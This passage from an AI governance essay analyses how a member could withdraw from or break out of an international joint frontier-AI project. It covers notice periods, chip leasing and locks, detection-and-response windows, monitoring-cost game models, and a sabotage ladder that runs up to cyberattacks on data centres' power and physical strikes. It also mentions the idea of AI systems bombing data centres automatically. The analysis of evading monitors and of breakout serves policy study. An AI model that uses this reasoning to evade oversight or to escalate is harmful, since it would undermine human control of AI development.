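But his argument works only if the signatories learn about the construction on its first day. They already have data centres, so four months would then let them start training at the same time as the outsider. If they learn two months later, they start two months behind. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which nobody could leave for its first 14 years or so, and the controversies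 over exits from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### What changes when the members build AI together

Finke's reason for a short notice period mostly does not apply to a joint project, because members could respond to an outsider by speeding up the project instead of leaving. But a member may also want to leave quickly because it no longer trusts the project, for instance after the United States has taken control of the data centres on its soil. If that member had to surrender its chips during a year's notice, it would lose its own computing power as well as access to those data centres.

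Small states would consider the exit terms before joining. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), earlier scholars expected exit clauses to encourage states to join, because a state can leave if others do or if conditions change. They also expected long notice periods to reduce sudden, opportunistic exits. Both effects would help a joint AI project, but a longer notice period that does more to prevent sudden exits also makes joining somewhat less attractive.

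MIRI's disarmament terms are also harder to justify in a joint project. Under its draft, every state gives up frontier AI, so a departing state is held to the same limits as everyone else. In a joint project, the remaining members would keep building more capable systems while demanding that the former member hand over its machines. A limit of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also take away most university clusters, and few governments would sign such terms.

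The remaining members would also struggle to justify protective actions. MIRI's draft justifies these actions as self-defence, on the view that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. States building superintelligence themselves could not make that argument convincingly. They would have to rely on narrower claims, mainly that the chips, models and methods belonged to the project.

### Tying the terms to the chips and the models

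A similar problem arises with nuclear fuel plants that several states own or run together. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the report of an expert group appointed by the agency's head, describes a breakout in which the host state expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control. The group wanted partners to agree in advance on the conditions for withdrawal and the penalties for breaking them.

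The experts compared two working enrichment companies. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and supplied its foreign investors with the product, but gave them no access to the technology. Urenco shared the technology among its three partner countries under a joint government committee. The experts thought that strict oversight of technology and staff, with expertise divided among the countries, could make a breakout from such a company "extremely difficult". But none of Urenco's partners had tried to break out, and those controls had not stopped Khan from taking centrifuge drawings to Pakistan.

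An investor leaving Eurodif would have had only money and supply contracts to settle, while a partner leaving Urenco might have had a working plant on its territory. A joint AI project would need exit terms for both cases, since some members would host large clusters and others would only use the models.

The most useful precedent, described in a footnote of the IAEA report, is a type of safeguards agreement under which inspections continue after the agreement ends. The inspections cover particular supplied items, along with any nuclear material that a state makes or processes with them, until the IAEA releases the items. The more common type of agreement covers a state as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and ends when the state leaves the treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, similarly continues to cover existing investments for twenty years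 after a state withdraws.

The founders of a joint project could use the same method and attach obligations to the chips and weights rather than to membership. Any model that a former member trained on project chips or developed from project weights would then stay under the project's rules. Inspectors would need access to check this, and a hostile government could refuse it. But the refusal would be a clear breach, and the remaining members would not have to argue about whether the state was still a member.

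The project should own the chips and lease them to the host's data centres. If each member owned the chips on its soil, a departing state could lawfully keep them. MIRI's draft separates ownership from custody and lets companies keep title to chips they place in monitored sites. Under the project's agreement, a departing member would return its leased chips in equal monthly batches from the start of the notice period. If it seized the rest six months into a twelve-month notice period, it would have 50,000 of the 100,000 chips.

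Deliveries of new chips and spare parts should stop when the member gives notice. If deliveries continued and the project's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a member that received its usual share would host four times as many chips after a year. The ten-month training run would then take about two and a half months in the middle case, where the member can use half of its chips.

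A member should lose access to the project's new methods on the day it gives notice. Suppose instead that it gives twelve months' notice and cannot use the chips for its own programme until the year is over, but keeps receiving the project's methods, which improve threefold a year. Its training run would shrink to a little over three months, and breakout would take about 22 months from the notice, compared with 23 for a member that leaves at once and learns nothing more. A year's notice with continued access to new methods would therefore give the remaining members no extra time.

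The project should employ researchers directly, so that a government cannot recall them by ending a secondment. The IAEA's experts thought multinational staff could hinder a breakout by the host, because partners would watch each other at work. After an exit, the remaining members could offer residence and jobs to the departing state's researchers. A 1992 American law set a precedent by providing up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists, and the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful work. In the example, the departing state would get back 150 technical staff and seven or eight senior researchers if half of its researchers stayed, but only 60 and three if four-fifths stayed.

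A departing member should lose its vote on anything that concerns its exit. If the United States left MacAskill's project and its 52 percent of the vote still counted, the others could never reach the two-thirds that enforcement requires. Under general treaty law, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other parties suspend a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it only if they all agree, although a state that the breach has specially harmed can act alone. The project's agreement can replace these rules, for example by ending benefits automatically.

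A member that gives proper notice and returns the chips could keep paid access to finished models for its hospitals and ministries. The IAEA report contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up their own enrichment get guaranteed fuel. The experts wanted a neutral and fair way to decide whether a state still qualified for the fuel. A departing member could also get a refund for its contribution to the chips, based on their value when it returned them.

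Such terms give a departing state a reason to leave in an orderly way, and the remaining members can withhold access or refunds without entering its territory. The shut-off and the return of chips both require some control over hardware already there.

### What notice adds in an orderly exit and in a seizure

Notice binds only a member that chooses to give it. To see how much depends on that choice, suppose that a member cannot use the hosted chips for its own programme until the notice expires, and that the agreement lets it keep them afterwards. It can still rebuild its software and bring home its staff in the meantime. The notice then adds time only if it lasts longer than this preparation:

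added months = notice period − months of preparation, or zero if the preparation takes longer

The table applies the rule to the stage estimates given earlier. It counts months from the day the member gives notice or seizes the chips, and assumes that the member has prepared nothing beforehand. The project stops sharing new methods on that day. The first row is for a member that has kept a copy of the weights and only trains it further. The other rows are for members that must train a model as good as the project's best model was on that day.

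| Member | Seizes the chips, gives no notice | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights and 100,000 chips | 6 months | 8 | 16 |
| Well placed, no weights | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Middle case | 23 | 23 | 29 |
| Badly placed | 43 | 43 | 43 |

Finke's four months would add two months at most, since even the best-placed member needs two to prepare. MIRI's twelve would add ten months for the fastest members and none for the slowest. This is useful because the remaining members have the most to fear from the fastest ones. But neither period adds any time if the departing member seizes the chips.

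Secret preparation widens the gap. If the middle member rebuilds its software and brings home its staff before it announces anything, and then seizes the chips, the others have 17 months before it succeeds. If it instead gives a year's notice and keeps to it, they have 29 months. The notice clause now adds its full twelve months, but only if a government that has deceived its partners for half a year then obeys it.

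Requiring a departing member to return chips would lengthen an orderly exit far more than requiring notice alone. If the middle member returned half of its 50,000 usable chips, its training run would take about 19 months, and with a year's notice the total would be 38 months. If it returned all of them and kept only the 5,000 chips in its universities and laboratories, the run would take eight years. These terms would add no time in a seizure unless a lock or an inspector could enforce them.

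The founders can make a seizure less attractive, and they can ensure that nobody mistakes it for a lawful exit. If the agreement requires a departing member to start returning chips in the first month of its year-long notice period, a missed batch shows the others early on that it does not mean to comply. If the agreement required nothing until the last day, a member could announce a proper withdrawal, prepare through the whole notice period and then keep everything, and the others would not learn until then that it was keeping the chips.

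A refund would persuade only some departing members to return their machines. At about $31,000 for each H100, the chips in the example cost $3.1 billion when new, so even a full refund would be less than 1 percent of the $500 billion that Leicht budgets for a frontier project. A government leaving to save money would probably return the machines for the refund, but one that wanted its own frontier programme would have little reason to. The notice clause is meant to slow down the second kind of government.

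## Would a longer breakout time keep the project together?

Chip locks, divided keys and long notice periods would all make a joint project slower, more expensive or less attractive to join. Founders would accept these drawbacks mainly because they hope a longer breakout time would make leaving less tempting. Wolfsthal made a similar argument for Iran's one-year target. A government has less to gain from leaving if it expects its partners to notice, agree on a response and carry it out before its own programme is competitive.

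Arms control gives this argument some support. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Wolfsthal argues that the United States consistently checked Russia's compliance and could respond in time, which helped keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage by violating agreements. But the prospect of a timely response did not deter Russia from violating them.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

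A pause agreement can hold only if detecting a breach and responding to it takes less time than the other side needs to catch up. Gan takes this condition from nuclear arms control, and cites a 1989 American assessment of the START treaty that also counted the time a government needs, between detection and response, to judge whether the cheating matters. In a joint project this judgment could be the slowest step, because several governments have to agree.

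The remaining members would learn of an open exit on the first day, but they might miss months of secret preparation before it. Enforcement under MacAskill's plan would then need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. In 1993 the UN Security Council took about two months to agree on a resolution that only asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The response could take effect within a week if chip licences expire weekly, but withholding spare parts could take years to work.

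Suppose the remaining members need one month to be sure what has happened, two to agree on a response and three to make it work, six months in all. The table compares this timeline with the stage estimates given earlier, for the case where the departing member prepares in secret and then seizes the chips. Months are counted from the seizure.

| Member | Final training run ends | Programme ready | Would a six-month response stop the run? |
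|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights and 100,000 chips | Month 2 | Month 4 | No |
| Well placed, no weights | Month 6 | Month 8 | No, it arrives as the run ends |
| Middle case | Month 14 | Month 17 | Yes, with 8 months to spare |
| Badly placed | Month 27 | Month 31 | Yes, with 21 months to spare |

The other members' response has to work before the training run ends. If they disabled the well-placed member's chips in month six, they would interrupt its testing, but that member would already have the trained model and could run it on a much smaller cluster.

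A longer breakout time is therefore most useful against members that could move fast. In the middle case, the other members already have time to respond, and a longer delay would mainly make up for their own slow decisions.

### When monitoring is worth its price

A government may not be deterred even if others have time to respond. Gan models a game between two rival powers that have agreed to pause frontier development for 36 months. Each can keep to the pause or secretly continue development, and the table shows what one country gets in each case.

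| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The figures combine the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control (4), the chance of a catastrophe and the cost of development. If both countries pause, for example, each has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and expects half of the control (2), at a cost of 0.2, so it gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

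Monitoring changes this because a country that learns of a secret advance in time can restart its own programme. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the response window is *w* months, that chance is

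1 − e^(−m × w)

Monitoring also has a cost, which Gan sets at 27 units for each unit of *m*. A country gains 1.5 units from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay for a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or an average of one finding every 18 months. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32 percent after 6.89 months. If the response window is shorter than that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

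The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. In the main example, where one country starts six months behind, the window falls from 12 months at the start to 6.89 months in month 18.9. From then on, the agreement no longer holds.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
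| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Each month of delay in responding shortens cooperation by about four months, so a project whose members argue for two months about what to do would lose about eight months of cooperation.

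Deterrence in this game also leaves a large risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, it would still have a 51 percent chance of success at the start of the pause. The agreement holds because a government doesn't gain from cheating on average, so it could fail if one government likes to gamble or misjudges the odds.

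Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and the game covers one round of decisions instead of years of renewals. Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium, so the model gives conditions under which cooperation could last but cannot predict that it would. The result of month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real agreement.

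### Members that start level

Gan's closest case to a member leaving with the weights is two rivals with equal capability and equal compute. If any lead is enough to win, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so there is no response window and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If the cheater needs a lead worth six months of full-speed progress, the window starts at six months, which is already too short. If it needs a lead worth twelve months, cooperation can hold until month 12.4.

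The departing member in the example has a tenth of the chips, though, and by Gan's assumption about compute would do research a third as fast as the remaining members. With that speed in the formula for equal rivals, the window for a six-month lead grows from 6 months to 14, and cooperation can hold until about month 16. If the member hosted only 20,000 chips and the others had 980,000, it would work at a seventh of their speed. The window would start at almost 24 months, and cooperation could hold until about month 28, by which point too little of the pause is left for a breakout to succeed.

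So limiting hosted chips strengthens an agreement in this model. But the calculation assumes the remaining members are paused. If they keep advancing, a small member can't overtake them, so it would leave to gain independence rather than a lead. A government that wants independence might not care how quickly its former partners restarted.

The calculation also assumes that both sides would win an equal share of control in a race. If the leader would instead win 60 percent, cooperation in the main example fails in month 2.9, because the weaker country also expects less from cooperating. MacAskill's eight smaller founders share 15 percent of the equity, so they may resemble this weaker country more than an equal one.

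Making membership more valuable could therefore help hold the project together as much as lengthening breakout time. Gan considers an agreement that also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This raises the payoff from cooperating only slightly, from 2.5 to about 2.6, but cooperation then lasts until month 25.5, more than six months longer. In a joint project, better access to the models or a larger share of the profits might have a similar effect.

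### Would the others carry out the response?

A threat deters only if the other members would carry it out. The most believable threat against a member that seizes its site is refusing to renew its chip licences, because the remaining members have already lost the machines. This threat depends on locks that don't exist yet.

Ending supplies is also a fairly believable threat, since it needs no force. But the companies that sell chips and parts would lose business. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far more pressure against harsher measures. And withholding spare parts would lengthen the training run in the middle case by only one to three and a half months.

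Sanctions probably work too slowly to stop a well-prepared member. From 1990 the United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, encouraged rebellion, carried out limited strikes and, in 2003, invaded. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Sanctions may well have held Iraq back, but the United States could not tell that they had. If a state needs 6 to 23 months to break out, sanctions would mainly affect it afterwards, when it wanted new chips.

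The remaining members could also respond by going faster, if the project had been slowing its work for safety reasons. In Gan's example, the betrayed country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But if governments believe the technology is as dangerous as the underlying scenario assumes, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather wait, and the other country knows it. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the threat is believable from the start, but there is too little to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails almost at once. Members of a project already working at full speed could not make this threat.

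### Sabotage as the last resort

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a harsher response. It predicts that states will disable any rival project that might give one country dominance or escape human control. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that powerful states are already in this situation.

They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures. It begins with spying, then covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or causing chips to fail more often. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on cooling and power, physical strikes on data centres, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They argue that defence is impractical because burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend making the ladder known in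 advance, building data centres far from cities, letting rivals inspect them and installing joint off-switches. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

Sabotage would be unusually effective against a small departing member. In the middle case, an undetected attack that ruined the final training run would set the member back ten months. If it retaliated in the same way, the remaining members could use their 900,000 chips to repeat a run of that size in 16 days. A member with one large campus and no chip supplier also has no easy way to rebuild.

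The political doubts are greater. The proposal concerns rivals that see each other's AI as a threat to their survival, and few governments would see a former partner's programme that way if it was months behind their own. A cyberattack on an ally's power supply could wreck the wider alliance, and the departing member would know how reluctant the others were to attack. Covert sabotage would be easier to approve than a strike but harder to threaten in public.

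Davidson points out another problem in Plan A, where each side can destroy the other's data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American machines, but it would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would be left with chips stored since before the deal, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, so carrying out its threat would leave China further behind. He suggests letting AI systems bomb data centres automatically, which shows how little he trusts governments to act. A joint project would not have quite the same problem after a small member left, because the others would keep nine-tenths of the machines.

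### Coercion by whoever holds the switch

Partners who can turn off a member's data centres to stop it from leaving can also turn them off to win a trade dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, makes this objection to the threat of mutual destruction. A country whose economy depended less on AI might trigger the destruction on purpose, and a country with unreliable partners might fear that one of them would trigger it on a whim. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign.

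The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements before anyone uses the switch. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree. The scenario's writers replied that even this would be better than no agreement, and that they would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one.

A joint project can do better, since its founders write the rules before anyone has broken them. They could let members refuse to renew a chip licence only after a panel had found a breach, and exempt the chips that run hospitals and ministries. But if the panel took two months, a member that left with the weights would finish its training run before the panel ruled. To avoid this, the founders could let licences lapse automatically after events that nobody can dispute, such as a state expelling inspectors,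 and use the panel for everything else.

Detection is harder under Plan A. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI programme had begun. A member's secret preparations would raise the same problem, though an open exit is much easier to recognise.

### What inspections give away

More monitoring makes a breakout harder to hide, but it also exposes secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why arms control is so rare. In their model, an agreement is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to reveal cheating but too low for the inspecting state to learn how to attack or outdo the state it inspects.

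Iraq had little left to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage.

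In the model, if inspections exposed no secrets, states could always reach an agreement, however quickly one of them could arm. Inspectors could watch closely enough to notice cheating at once, and the other states would be no worse off than if they had never signed. By this reasoning, a short breakout time rules out an agreement only because the monitoring it requires is too intrusive. Gan reaches a less hopeful result because monitoring costs money in Gan's model, and a shorter breakout time requires more monitoring. Gan leaves out the exposure of secrets, so the real burden of monitoring could be greater.

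In a joint project, members would already work in each other's data centres, and MacAskill's founders are mostly democracies with a free press and civilian AI companies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky in such countries. But the project would also have to check that no member was training a large model elsewhere, perhaps in a military or intelligence facility, where inspections could expose secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could inspect such a site and report only whether it complied, but calls the idea speculative. Until something like that works, the project could concentrate on limits that partners can check from outside, such as the size of data centres, much as the naval powers did with ships.

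### Restrained compute that is quick to redirect

A project that slows its AI research but keeps buying chips makes a very fast breakout possible. Davidson compares this to stacking dry tinder inside a city while trying to control a fire. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of automated AI research about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the burst would take a day or less.

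If the project in the example grew a hundredfold and the departing member still hosted a tenth of its compute, the member would have ten million H100-equivalents. A run the size of Grok 4's would then take a day and a half instead of 145 days, and no group of governments could respond in that time.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips and letting capability grow slowly through better methods. This would keep breakouts slower, and a project could add chips later much more easily than it could destroy chips that companies had already bought. But he accepts that capability gained through more chips is probably safer, and that methods leak more easily than hardware. A member leaving a joint project would benefit from leaked methods if it had kept its researchers, and from spare chips if it hosted a large site. Capping the number of chips each member hosts, rather than its share of the total,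 would deal with the problem of spare chips without stopping the project from growing elsewhere.

### Leaving before the door closes

Tighter controls meant to keep members in can prompt them to leave before the controls take effect. Suppose the project announces that it will fit an 18-month lock to every chip next year. In the middle case, a member that leaves before then needs 23 months to break out, and one that leaves afterwards needs 35. A government considering an exit therefore has a reason to decide quickly. The pressure is greater if it expects another state to break out, because, as Davidson notes, it is then tempted to go first.

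Gan's result raises a similar difficulty. If members know that the agreement will stop holding in month 19, they have less reason to spend month 12 complying with it instead of preparing. The game does not capture this because it treats each review separately. Members could start preparing well before the date when cooperation fails in the model.

The founders can avoid a sudden deadline by fitting locks only to new chips. If compute doubles every six months, then after a year three-quarters of the chips on a member's territory would have locks, and no month would be a much better time to leave than the one before. The member could still seize its older chips at any time, but the compute they provide would shrink each year relative to everybody else's. A member that is due a large delivery of chips or access to a new model also has a reason to wait.

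### A member too large to deter

These arguments mostly concern small members. The United States would lose little computing power by leaving, because half of the project's machines are on its territory and American companies hold many more. Its breakout time could therefore be close to zero. The Iran agreement broke down after the United States left.

In Gan's model, an agreement also ends sooner when one member is dominant. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks as the leader installs more chips, and the leader needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress to win, cooperation fails in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

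The other founders would have some leverage. If the United States had accepted locks on its chips, they could refuse to sign the licences. If Taiwan and the founders in the chip supply chain stopped supplying the United States, it would keep its installed machines, but after a year it would have only a quarter of the compute it could otherwise expect, assuming the same six-month doubling. A complete embargo seems unlikely because it would also hurt the supplying countries' own companies, which rely on American chip designs and customers.

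Moving more of the machines abroad would lengthen America's breakout time, but make the project less attractive to America, the only founder that could build frontier AI without the others.
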